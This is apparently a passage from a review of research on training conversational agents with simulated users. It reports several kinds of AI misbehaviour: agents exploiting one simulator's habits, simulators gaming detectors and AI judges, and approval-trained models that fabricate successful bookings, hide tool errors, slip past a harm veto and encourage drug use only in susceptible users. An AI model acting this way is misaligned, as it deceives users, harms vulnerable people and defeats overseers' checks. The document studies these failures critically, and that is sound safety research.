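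However, Liu, Zhang and colleagues used this score in training only for the charity task. In the other three tasks, the weight *w*<sub>3</sub> was zero, so the user earned reward only for resistance. The only restraint on the user was a penalty for drifting too far from its starting policy, which imitated human conversations.

The agent also starts by imitating human conversations. The charity training runs for 100 rounds. In each round, the agent practises in 80 conversations, then updates, while the user stays frozen. The user then updates while the agent stays frozen, and the student retrains to match the teacher on the new conversations.

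### Results on four tasks

The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter agent with "hard" simulated users. The first number is the percentage of conversations that succeeded within eight exchanges. The number in brackets includes only successes in which the user behaved rationally, with an average *q* of at least 0.70 up to that point. One irrational reply disqualifies a success that took six exchanges or fewer. The supervised agent only imitates human conversations. The planner-only agent uses MASP's hand-built planning prompts but not its adversarial training.

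| Task | MASP | Supervised | Planner-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity persuasion | 78.8 (56.6) | 57.6 (45.5) | 61.6 (38.4) |
| Emotional support | 100.0 (96.4) | 39.0 (33.3) | 98.0 (91.8) |
| Bargaining | 62.1 (25.9) | 55.8 (23.4) | 31.5 (9.1) |
| Empathy | 7.2 (4.8) | 2.2 (1.3) | 3.7 (2.4) |

The charity result is the most informative. MASP leads supervised training by 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 33. It leads by 11 points in rational successes, but the confidence interval for that lead includes zero. Both intervals come from 99 test conversations and don't account for variation between training runs.

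MASP also owes much of its charity result to two prompts that guide the agent at test time, one for opening the conversation and one for closing the deal. With neither prompt, its success rate fell to 62.6%, only 5 points above the supervised agent. With only the opening prompt removed, success was 72.7%, but rational success fell by half, to 28.3%. The agent apparently asked for a commitment early, and some simulated users agreed before they had much reason to.

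The emotional-support scores are so high partly because a user feeling "better" counts as success. The smaller 0.6-billion-parameter agent had 195 successes with hard users, but only one user's problem was resolved, and the other 194 users only felt better. Success on the empathy task requires clear evidence that the user feels understood and steadier, and every method did badly on it. In bargaining, any deal at or below the seller's price counts as success.

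The training also probably did not make users harder in every task. The success rate of MASP's 4-billion-parameter agent fell from 85.9% with the imitation user to 78.8% with the adversarially trained user in the charity task, and from 9.2% to 7.2% in the empathy task, but it rose from 99% to 100% in emotional support. In bargaining, the trained seller accepted deals that favoured the buyer more often than the imitation seller did, so the researchers labelled the trained seller "soft" and the imitation seller "hard".

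The seller, trained without the rationality score, became the kind of pushover that MASP was meant to replace. The agent closed a successful deal with it 68.9% of the time, but only 7.3% of conversations counted as rational successes. The missing score may not be the cause, since the tasks differ in other ways, but only the charity task properly tests MASP's central idea.

All of these testers are simulated, and nobody has tested MASP's agent with real users. The agent also had an advantage in the charity task, because the hard user came from the same adversarial training. A further test with three simulated users eases this concern, since MASP's worst success rate was 73.7%, compared with 61.6% for the planner-only agent. Human annotators agreed with the rationality judge on 91.8% of the replies they checked, which supports the scoring.

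### Progress or manipulation

MASP rewards an agent for changing what a user thinks and feels. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent's claims are true or whether the change is good for the user. A refusal always counts as a failure, even when the user can't afford to give.

The progress formula adds to this concern because it gives the texts little weight. MASP turns each text into a vector of length 1, and the matrix *A* then divides the texts' contribution by 3*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in each vector. Together, the belief, desire and intention can contribute at most 4/*d*, which is less than 0.004 if the vectors have more than 1,000 dimensions. The three numbers can contribute hundreds of times as much.

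Suppose a user starts the charity task with receptivity 0.3, confidence 0.5 and a neutral emotional tone of 0, and the targets are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. If the agent raises receptivity to 0.65 and changes nothing else, it has covered about 30% of the distance to the target, even though the user believes nothing new. If the code follows the published formula, the agent earns reward mostly for making users more receptive, more confident and more cheerful, which it might do with flattery as well as with good information.

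The rationality judge offers limited protection. Under its instructions, a rational user changes their mind when the assistant gives "a concrete and honest reason". But the judge is given only the task, the user's state and the latest exchange, so it cannot check a statistic that the agent made up. Its score also goes to the user, so the agent is not penalized for a lie that a rational person would believe.

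Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that 10 of the 21 failures with hard users in the charity task involved repeated pressure, and in some the agent kept asking after the user had clearly refused for financial reasons. They suggest that when a user is unreceptive, the agent should offer more information or end the conversation politely. These failures aren't evidence that MASP taught manipulation, since nobody measured the agent's honesty. Williams and colleagues did find manipulation in models trained on simulated users' approval.

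A safer reward would depend on whether the agent's claims match known facts, and would count an informed refusal as an acceptable outcome. It would also have to stop giving credit for receptivity in itself.

### Thirteen awkward habits

In MASP, the simulated user earns reward when the agent fails to persuade it. In *MIMESIS*, by Phan, Huynh and colleagues at Meta (2026), the simulated user instead earns reward for behaving in specific difficult ways, whether or not the agent succeeds, so it has no direct incentive to become impossible to deal with.

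The behaviours come from ThoughtTrace, a dataset of people's conversations with an assistant, along with their explanations of why they wrote their messages and what they thought of the replies. GPT-5.6 searched 2,155 of these conversations for uncooperative behaviour and merged what it found into thirteen types.

Some types withhold information or get it wrong. They judge answers by a standard they never stated, won't answer a clarifying question, leave out a fact and then blame the agent for not guessing it, or treat something false as established. Other types change the task or make it unmanageable. They add requirements after the agent has made progress, rule out its solution with new restrictions, switch goals, contradict themselves, put too many requests into one message, insist on something that policy forbids, or give up. Of the remaining two types, one is impatient without offering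 any useful correction, and the other uses belittling or entitled language.

Unstated standards were the most common type, with 285 instances. These would often be absent from an ordinary chat log, because the user's complaint appears only in their private explanation.

MIMESIS comes in versions with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each was first trained on 21 million examples to predict what a person would write next, and then on ThoughtTrace to write a private thought before each message. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning on 23 existing simulation tasks and a new one for the thirteen behaviours.

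In the new task, the simulator plays a customer with a set of records, a list of company policies and usually one assigned behaviour. It sends up to eight messages to a frozen support agent. A judge then scores whether the behaviour appeared (*e*), whether it came at a suitable moment (*p*), whether the conversation was natural (*n*) and whether the user stayed consistent with the scenario (*c*):

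$$r=\frac{2e+1.5p+n+0.5c}{5}$$

The reward is halved if the simulator describes its behaviour instead of showing it, for instance by announcing that it will now act as a frustrated customer. At first, 41% of the 9-billion-parameter model's conversations had this fault, but the fault largely disappeared within 50 training steps.

To keep the difficulty meaningful, the simulated user's behavior must fit the scenario. A false premise must contradict a recorded fact, withheld information must be something the user has, and an infeasible request must conflict with a stated policy. These rules are a fairly weak training signal because consistency with the scenario makes up only a tenth of the reward, so a simulated user that ignored the scenario but did everything else perfectly would still score 0.9.

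A third of the scenarios assign no difficult behaviour. The trained simulators scored 0.98 to 0.99 for cooperation in held-out scenarios of this kind, so they had not become difficult all the time. This matters because an agent that trains with them also has to serve ordinary customers.

### How real the difficulty is

MIMESIS can still overdo a trait. In one example, a customer who valued privacy wanted to change an order. The real person asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave both. Playing the same customer, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave them without hesitation. The smaller MIMESIS model hesitated and then cooperated, while the larger one kept refusing to identify itself and asked for a transfer. If a user never passes the identity check, an agent can finish the task only by skipping it. Rewarding finished tasks would encourage the agent to skip the check unless the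 judge penalised doing so.

Phan and colleagues report that customer-service agents succeed about as often with MIMESIS as with people, and far more often when leading chat models play the user. The comparison may not be fair. The 63.6% success rate they give for human users matches the rate Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2 as the agent, but the simulated users dealt with GPT-5.5. If the human figure comes from the earlier study, part of the gap between chat models and people may be due to a better agent rather than easier users.

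Conversations with MIMESIS are also still easy to tell from human ones. On one benchmark, a judge's accuracy at doing so was 38.7 points away from chance, equivalent to about 89% accuracy. For Claude Opus 5, the best of the chat models, the equivalent was 92%. A policy in training could probably learn to distinguish MIMESIS from human users too.

### Whether agents improve

To test MIMESIS in training, Phan and colleagues froze it and used it as the simulated user while training an 8-billion-parameter agent on five kinds of task, including customer service, travel planning and persuasion. They trained another copy of the agent with GPT-5.5 as the user. They then tested both agents with nine other simulated users on those five kinds of task and three new ones.

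The untrained agent averaged about 18.5 points across the nine users. Training with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user raised this to 26.1, and training with MIMESIS raised it to 29.5. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher than the GPT-5.5-trained agent with all nine users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. This consistency is good evidence that it had learned more than the habits of one simulator, although training with GPT-5.5 also produced most of the improvement over the untrained agent.

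Another method raised the average to 31.1. After each exchange, a coaching model reads the simulated user's private thought and next message, and writes a note on how the agent could have done better. A copy of the agent then uses the note to rate each word of the original reply. Training gives more weight to words that the note makes more likely. The finished agent does not see the notes or the thoughts.

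The gains were small in customer service, where one might expect practice with awkward customers to help most. The average score across the nine users was about 14.1 after training with GPT-5.5, 15.6 with MIMESIS and 14.3 with MIMESIS and coaching. The researchers did not train an agent against a version of MIMESIS without the thirteen behaviours. They showed that the behaviours make the simulator more realistic, but the agent's improvement may come from MIMESIS's training on human conversations. The results of Suh and colleagues suggest that such training alone can help.

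The persuasion task raises the same problem as MASP, because its reward measures how far the user's stance moves. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards can favour manipulation and that higher scores don't show that users benefit. They also say that nobody has yet tested whether the agent's improvement carries over to human users.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest human test. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates descriptions of difficult users, and the search favours programs whose users resemble real ones and cover much of their variety. The generated users include a distracted commuter and a sceptic who guards their privacy. The researchers used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, fine-tuning one agent on successful conversations with a mixture of these users and ordinary simulated ones,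 and another on successful conversations with the ordinary ones alone.

In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first agent completed 36.4% of its tasks and the second 29.5%. People reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats with the first agent and 18.6% with the second. With about 120 chats per agent, chance could easily produce a seven-point gap in task completion, although the first agent's advantage looked larger in comparisons within the same tasks. The difference in unwanted actions is somewhat stronger evidence that the first agent is better, and it matters more to a customer whose order an agent could change by mistake.

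## LOGIGEN: agents that exploit one simulated user

An agent that trains with only one simulated customer can raise its reward by learning that customer's habits, without getting better at the job. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this user-simulator hacking and test for it. Their experiment is useful because a program calculated the reward, so the agents had no AI judge to fool.

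### A reward computed from a database

LOGIGEN, developed at Baidu and Tsinghua University, generates practice tasks for customer-service agents. Each task has a policy document, a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a description of what the customer wants. In one example, employees book business trips, and any flight over $1,000 needs a manager's approval. Rules built into the database block forbidden changes.

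LOGIGEN uses language models to write more than 20,000 tasks. One model writes the policy and turns it into database rules. Another fills the database with awkward cases, such as a resource with only one place left. Two more play a customer and a consultant, and work through a request until they find changes that the rules allow. The state of the database at the end of their session becomes the target for the task.

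During training, DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, simulates the customer. It receives the customer's goal but not the steps to achieve it. The agent has the policy and the tools, and must get any other information it needs from the conversation. The conversation ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal or after 50 turns.

The reward depends on *D*, the number of database rows that differ from the target, ignoring technical details such as timestamps. If *D*<sub>0</sub> is the number at the start and *D<sub>t</sub>* the number at turn *t*, progress is

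$$P_t=1-\frac{\min(D_t,\,D_0)}{D_0}$$

The reward for an action is the change in *P*, and an attempt to break a rule incurs a fixed penalty. Suppose a traveller wants to cancel a flight and book a hotel. Cancelling the flight changes one row, which counts as two differences (the old version and the new one). Booking the hotel adds one row, which counts as one difference, so *D*<sub>0</sub> is 3. Cancelling the flight therefore earns 2/3, booking the right hotel earns 1/3, and booking the wrong one loses 1/3.

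The training algorithm is a version of GRPO that also penalises individual steps that lose progress, even when the conversation ends well. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters went through a short stage of imitation and then this training, and its score rose from 40.7% to 79.5% on tau-squared-bench, a test of customer service for shops, airlines and telecoms companies. But DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and the test, so the score can't be used to measure how much the agent relied on that model's habits. The 80.0% that Zeng and colleagues list for GPT-5 came from tests in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the customer.

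The program checks only the database, so an agent can't earn this reward by sounding helpful. The agent can still exploit the simulated customer, who supplies the information it needs and decides when to end the conversation.

### One customer at two temperatures

Temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of words. The model gives each possible next word a score *z*, and at temperature *T* it picks word *i* with probability

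$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and one scores a point higher than the other. The model picks the higher-scoring word 73% of the time at a temperature of 1.0, and 99.995% of the time at 0.1. A simulated customer's replies to the same situation therefore vary at 1.0 but are nearly identical at 0.1.

Zeng and colleagues trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on some of the LOGIGEN tasks, without the imitation stage. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer, at temperature 0.1 for one copy and 1.0 for the other. They then tested both agents on tau-squared-bench, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 simulating the customer.

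The low-temperature agent's training reward rose faster and stayed higher than the high-temperature agent's. Its test scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 also stayed high, but its scores with GPT-4.1 rose and then fell. On the retail tasks, they peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The high-temperature agent's scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and eventually passed the low-temperature agent's.

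A developer who relied on training reward alone would have chosen the wrong agent. Testing with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated customer would not have revealed the problem, even on new tasks, because the agent had already learned that customer's habits.

### What the low-temperature agent probably learned

Zeng and colleagues think the agent learned to phrase its questions in ways that reliably drew hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. For instance, it might have learned that a vague "Anything else?" made the simulated customer list every remaining requirement. At low temperature this would work nearly every time, so training would reinforce it. An agent that relied on it would do badly with a customer who just answered "no".

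This is plausible, but the researchers don't identify any such phrase or show a conversation in which the agent exploits the customer. The agent may simply have trained on too little variety and become worse at handling replies it rarely encountered, which would produce the same fall with GPT-4.1. The higher training reward could also have a cause other than exploitation. A customer at a temperature of 1.0 probably makes more random mistakes, such as leaving out a detail or stopping early, and these would lower even a good agent's reward.

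A more direct test would be to find phrases that became common during training, remove them from the agent's messages, and measure whether its success with DeepSeek-V3.2 fell. The study also used only one unfamiliar customer model and reports no repeat runs. It shows that an agent can get worse with one simulated customer while doing well with another, but not how either agent would do with people.

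A small experiment in Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Not Every User Says It All*, suggests that agents don't always become more dependent on the simulated customer they train with as training continues. One of two OpenAI open-weight models, with 20 billion or 120 billion parameters, simulated the customer. After four passes through the training tasks, agents did better with the customer they had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. After eight passes, they did better with the other customer.

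*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup with a clearer route to exploitation. The simulated user knows the correct answer to the task, and the agent earns reward when its final answer matches. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary language models playing this user tended to accept wrong answers or reveal the right one too early. An agent that gets the user to reveal the answer can earn full reward without solving the task.

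Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an agent's average reward with simulated users, *J*<sub>sim</sub>, can be from its average reward with real ones, *J*<sub>real</sub>:

$$|J_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{sim}}|\le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

Here *H* is the number of turns, *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward per turn, and *δ<sub>i</sub>* measures how differently the simulated and real users would respond at turn *i*. Early differences count most because they affect the rest of the conversation. If *δ* is the same at every turn, the sum is *δH*(*H* + 1)/2, which grows from 55*δ* for ten turns to 210*δ* for twenty.

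This worst-case limit is too loose to be much use as a guarantee. With *R*<sub>max</sub> = 1 and *δ* = 0.02, it is 1.1 for ten turns, which is more than the whole reward for a LOGIGEN task. The formula does clarify one danger, which is that training can increase *δ*, because *δ* depends on what the agent says. A simulator may respond realistically to an untrained agent, but training can lead the agent towards the questions that the simulator answers too generously.

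### How far simulated customers are from people

Zhou and colleagues, who compared simulated customers with 451 people, also score the difference with a User-Sim Index, which averages six scores and runs from 0 to 100. Four of the scores compare behaviour: how users write, release information, ask for clarification, and react when things go wrong. The other two measure whether the agent succeeds as often with simulated users as with people, and whether the simulator rates conversations as people do.

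If simulated users do something at rate *M* and people do it at rate *N*, the score for that behaviour is

$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,N)}{M+N}$$

GPT-4o wrote short messages 1% of the time, compared with 29% for people, which gives a score of about 7. The best simulator overall was DeepSeek-V3.1, an earlier version of the model that plays LOGIGEN's customer. It scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. DeepSeek-V3.1 came fairly close to people in how it reacted to problems (87.6 against 93.5), but not in how it wrote (45.1 against 87.4).

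A high index does not rule out faults that an agent could exploit. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, deliberately gave simulated users ten kinds of fault, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. The measures adapted from the User-Sim study detected none of them, and three other sets of measures detected five or six each. The team's own measures detected all ten, but the team had also chosen the faults. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the index, which came from customer service, because these users asked agents to build things like apps and documents. Still, an agent would learn to exploit a user that approves broken work, even if that user's writing style was realistic.

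Zhou and colleagues also found that the benchmark's reward had little to do with how people judged the service. The benchmark, an earlier version of tau-squared-bench, checks the final database much as LOGIGEN does. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, compared with about 67% of those that passed. They judged the other 33% of passing conversations to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency and other qualities were also nearly the same for both groups.

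When people and the database check disagree, either can be wrong. Customers can't see the database, so they may believe an agent that wrongly says it has changed a booking. The benchmark has known errors, and it can fail an agent for solving a problem in an unexpected but acceptable way. An exact check is still a good defence against an agent that only talks well, but training on that check alone doesn't reward much of what customers notice. Ratings from a language model would not fill this gap, since GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by more than half the length of the scale.

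### When trained assistants met people

The best evidence on whether the choice of simulated user matters to people comes from Suh and colleagues. Their participants preferred the assistant trained with an imitator of real users to the untrained version, but did not prefer the assistant trained with a role-playing model to the untrained version. When participants compared the two trained assistants directly, they preferred the one trained with the imitator 57.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 53.4% to 61.1%).

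Participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least five turns, and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn. They often found the assistant trained with the role-player thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points. They described the other assistant as more natural and attentive to context, though its replies were sometimes too long.

Training with the role-player raised its assistant's score with an unfamiliar simulated user, the imitator, from 60.9 to 72.9 out of 100, whereas low-temperature training in LOGIGEN eventually made the agent worse with unfamiliar simulated users. Yet people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained version. One possible reason is that the same AI judges scored both the training and this test, so the assistant may have learned to produce responses they score highly. The GPT-4.1 test in LOGIGEN exposed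 a problem, but an agent that passed it could still disappoint real customers.

These results may not apply directly to customer service, because the assistants used no tools and the imitator's benefit depended on the task. On an automated benchmark, the imitator's assistant met about 13 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the role-player's did, but there was no clear difference in mathematics or coding. Simulated users may matter less when success depends mainly on finding a correct answer. In customer service, however, the agent often can't find the right answer until the customer supplies the missing facts.

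### More varied customers

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to vary a simulated customer, and it helped in LOGIGEN. But it mostly changes how the same character expresses itself, so a cooperative customer at a temperature of 1.0 is probably still cooperative. Giving the role-player different personalities changes more. In the automated tests by Suh and colleagues, it raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 55.4% to 61.3%, while the imitator raised it to 68.4%.

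Bao and colleagues tested whether training an agent with less informative customers helps it serve such customers. They gave each sentence in the customer's replies a 0.2 or 0.4 probability of being replaced by a note that it was inaudible. The customer didn't know which sentences the agent had missed. The agent therefore received less information, but the customer's goals and personality stayed the same.

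On the retail tasks of tau-squared-bench, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with clear customers succeeded 53.9% of the time with clear customers and 41.2% when 40% of sentences were missing. An agent trained with 40% of sentences missing did worse in both cases, at 47.1% and 39.2%. Mixing clear and unclear customers, or gradually making them less clear, produced no improvement beyond the normal variation between runs. Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask for information five times as often after a gap, but barely changed its success rate.

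The problem seems to be that the agent couldn't learn which of its actions had helped. Ordinary GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, whether the agent asks a good question or pointlessly repeats a search. Bao and colleagues' alternative, STAGPO, has the agent write down what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. The algorithm then compares turns from different conversations that reached a similar point. On a set of booking tasks with 40% of sentences missing, a 2-billion-parameter agent succeeded 76.8% of the time with STAGPO and 72.0% with GRPO.

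Unlike the GRPO agent, the STAGPO agent also started by imitating 33 example conversations. This probably doesn't explain the result, since another method with the same start reached only 57.9%. Training with harder customers can evidently help if the algorithm can identify what the agent did well. However, the same model played the customer throughout the main experiments, so they don't show whether STAGPO prevents an agent from exploiting patterns in one model's behavior.

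### Several customer models

Zeng and colleagues suggest using several models as customers, but they did not test this. Using several should reduce the benefit of a trick that works on only one model. With four equally common customers, such a trick would bring a quarter of the benefit it would bring if the vulnerable customer were the only one. An agent could get round this by working out which model it was talking to and using a different trick for each.

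Using several models to simulate customers protects better against one model's quirks than against habits the models share. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, most general-purpose models made the agent's job easier than people did. An agent trained with four such models might learn to depend on customers who volunteer everything, and a test with a fifth wouldn't expose this.

The choice of model to play the customer also matters, even when there is only one customer. In tests by Phan and colleagues, the agent trained only with MIMESIS did better than the one trained only with GPT-5.5 with all nine unfamiliar simulated users. Training with one customer that behaves realistically may help an agent more than training with several that differ only superficially.

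### A detector that keeps learning

*DIAL* made simulated therapy users more realistic by training them against a detector that tries to tell them from real people. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, use a similar idea to train UserLM-2.0, a general-purpose simulated user with 8 billion parameters. It starts by imitating people's messages to chatbots, then goes through reinforcement learning with the reward

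$$r=r_{\text{quality}}\times(r_{\text{coverage}}+r_{\text{naturalness}}+r_{\text{ending}})$$

The quality score is zero if the simulated user copies out its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and one otherwise. Coverage measures how much of its goal the simulated user conveys in the conversation, and the ending score rewards stopping at the right time. The naturalness score is one if the detector classifies the user as probably human, and zero otherwise.

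The detector retrains every 25 steps on a mixture of recent and older conversations. When Gul and colleagues used a fixed detector instead, the simulated user learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. In the final tests, 11.3% of that simulator's conversations passed for human with at least one of three detectors, compared with 42.0% for a simulator trained without a naturalness reward and 71.8% for one trained with the retrained detector.

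The researchers call a conversation valid if it also covers at least 80% of the goal, ends properly and passes the quality check. 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. UserLM-2.0's advantage was largest on complex tasks, though only 12.6% of its conversations were valid when the goal had seven parts. A simulated customer who omits part of the goal could be a serious problem in training like LOGIGEN's, because the agent would lose reward for not doing something it was never asked to do.

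A new detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0's conversations can still easily distinguish them from real ones. It gave them an average 9.4% chance of being real, compared with 25.3% for the simulator before reinforcement learning and 96.4% for actual people. Reinforcement learning made the simulator much better at staying on task, but apparently also left more consistent signs that it was a simulator. An agent that practised with it for long enough might learn to recognise them.

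Training a simulator with AI judges carries similar risks. *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated people on a large collection of human behaviour. In one social task, the models learned to say in the dialogue that their relationship deserved a perfect score. The researchers detected this manipulation in 20% to 25% of conversations, and a penalty reduced it almost to zero. When other judges subtracted points for mistakes, the models gave short, empty replies such as "I'm fine", which contained little to mark down.

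The finished ODYSSIM model scored 93.2 for its reactions on the User-Sim Index, almost the same as people's 93.5, although its overall index was no higher than DeepSeek-V3.1's. Realistic reactions make a simulator more promising for training, but Gul and colleagues did not train any assistants with UserLM-2.0. They also built and tested it only for ordinary chat, so nobody yet knows whether it would be a better simulated customer for training an agent that can change a database.

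## Training on user approval: models that manipulate susceptible users

LOGIGEN's reward came from a database, so exploiting the simulated customer helped an agent only if it led to the right database changes. When the reward is the user's approval, an agent can increase it directly by exploiting the user. Good help usually wins approval, but flattery, false reassurance and permission to do something harmful can too, and some people reward these more than others do.

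Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on the approval of simulated users. The models are small and old by today's standards, but the work still shows that training can produce a model that harms a few users and treats everyone else well.

### Four situations

Williams and colleagues built four settings in which the reply that pleases the user may be a bad one.

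| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A continuing problem, such as gambling, drug use or violence | Encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | Hide that the booking tool had failed |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | A question that hints at the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

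Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. The model in training, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, then replied once or twice to each. Before training, it behaved well in almost all of the conversations, except for some of those about advice.

A second language model predicted how the user would rate each reply from 1 to 10. In the therapy setting, its instructions stated what the user wanted, for example that the chatbot should affirm a decision to overspend. If the rating model gave rating *k* a probability *p<sub>k</sub>*, the reward was the average

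$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{10}k\,p_k$$

In each round, the researchers labelled the top sixteenth of the conversations "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth "thumbs down". They then trained the model on these conversations using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which works with replies marked good or bad, and started the next round with the updated model. This imitates a company that keeps retraining its chatbot on users' reactions.

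The researchers measured harm by having GPT-4o-mini score conversations for particular faults, such as encouraging a dangerous habit. In the advice setting, they measured how often the simulated user took the harmful action. They tested the version of each model that had earned the most reward, since a developer would probably choose that one.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

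### The false booking

In the booking setting, the tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated user disliked errors, so an assistant that admitted the failure usually got a low rating. After training, the assistant typically made up booking details and told the user that the booking had worked. Sometimes it asked for more information as if it had not yet tried to book. It also cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

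A real customer would find out eventually, but only after giving the rating. The assistant's instructions also made the trick easy for the assistant to discover, because they stated that users would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. But the instructions allowed ticket details only from a successful search, so the invented bookings broke an explicit rule.

### Finding the susceptible 2%

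In these first experiments, harmful behavior could win every simulated user's approval. This is plausible for a hidden booking error, which would fool almost anyone, but not for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed susceptible users, whom they call "gameable", with users who wanted the chatbot to discourage the harmful habit. The model also received notes about each user, which might describe a susceptible user as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and another user as independent.

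When the researchers reduced the share of susceptible users to 2%, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users about as often as when they were much more common. It behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

A model trained on users of whom 10% were susceptible was tested on two versions of the same man, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was exhausted at work. The model urged him to take the drug when the notes about him described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it told him not to take it and suggested exercise or meditation.

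A model can learn to target susceptible users even when the notes about them don't mention vulnerability. In another experiment, half the users were susceptible, and the notes differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. The researchers suggest that a word like "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful, so it takes longer to learn that harmful replies are rewarded.

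### Why averages favour targeting and hide it

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 20 are susceptible. Ordinary users rate honest advice 8 and harmful encouragement 3. Susceptible users rate honest advice 4 and harmful encouragement 9.

| Policy | Average rating | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 7.92 | 0% |
| Encourages everyone | 3.12 | 100% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 8.02 | 2% |

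Encouraging every user would sharply lower the average rating, so training will not favour it. Once the model can tell the groups apart, it can encourage only the 20 susceptible users, which raises each of their ratings by 5 points and leaves the other 980 users' ratings unchanged. The average rises by only 0.1, but training still favours the targeting because no ratings fall to offset the gain.

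A safety score averaged over the same users would give the targeting policy 98 out of 100, even though it fails every susceptible user. A policy that made harmful mistakes with a random 3% of users would score 97. If the test prompts contained no sign that a user is susceptible, the targeting policy would score 100.

Targeting does require the model to identify susceptible users fairly reliably. If *p* is the probability that a particular user is susceptible, encouragement changes the expected rating by

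$$5p-5(1-p)=10p-5$$

so with these ratings it pays only when *p* is above one half. Williams and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the opening situations were identical for both groups and half the users were susceptible. The model had to work out who was who during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others, so about 79% of the harmful conversations involved susceptible users. With the same error rates and only 2% susceptible users, that figure would fall to about 7%, and the ratings in the example would favour honesty.

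Being rare therefore gives susceptible users some protection when the signs that identify them are unclear. The 2% result came from notes that separated the groups well, and a chatbot that remembers months of conversations with the same person may have equally good information.

In a blog post about *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of susceptible users in the training data probably matters more than their share. A large company could have plenty of examples from even a very rare group.

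### Safety data and vetoes

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by adding examples of safe behaviour from two public datasets to every round of training. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, harm fell only slightly in some settings, and the therapy model remained harmful.

The safety data did improve the therapy model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked. Even without the safety data, approval training often barely changed the scores, and with 2% susceptible users they were no different from the original model's. The test prompts contained nothing to trigger the harmful behaviour. A reader of the blog post suggested adding notes about susceptible users to the tests. The researchers said they would try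 this and expected it to reveal much more sycophancy and toxicity.

The other remedy was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before the model could learn from them. The researchers tried basing the veto on a simple question about harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best and none solved the problem.

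In the booking setting, the veto stopped the assistant from learning to falsely claim success. The assistant instead learned to steer users away from booking, and the veto model usually allowed this. For example, when a flight search for a trip to Bali failed, a veto-trained assistant planned to suggest other dates or destinations and left the error out of its plan. The veto model had access to the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

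GPT-4o-mini also measured the final harm, and it detected this steering when asked about it specifically. A more precise veto might therefore have worked better. But a developer would have to know about the tactic before writing the question, and training might then produce a different tactic.

The veto failed differently in the therapy and political settings. It removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model became harmful anyway because, among the conversations that remained, slightly worse replies still earned higher ratings than slightly better ones. The model learned to give worse replies, and its replies became worse than any in the conversations it was trained on. By the end of training, the veto was rejecting almost all of the model's therapy conversations.

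This failure is more worrying because removing every clearly harmful example may not be enough to prevent it. The ratings of acceptable replies also have to favor good behavior. But the rising number of vetoes warns the developer, and the same veto model could block most of the harmful replies before they reached real users.

### Reasoning that justifies the reward

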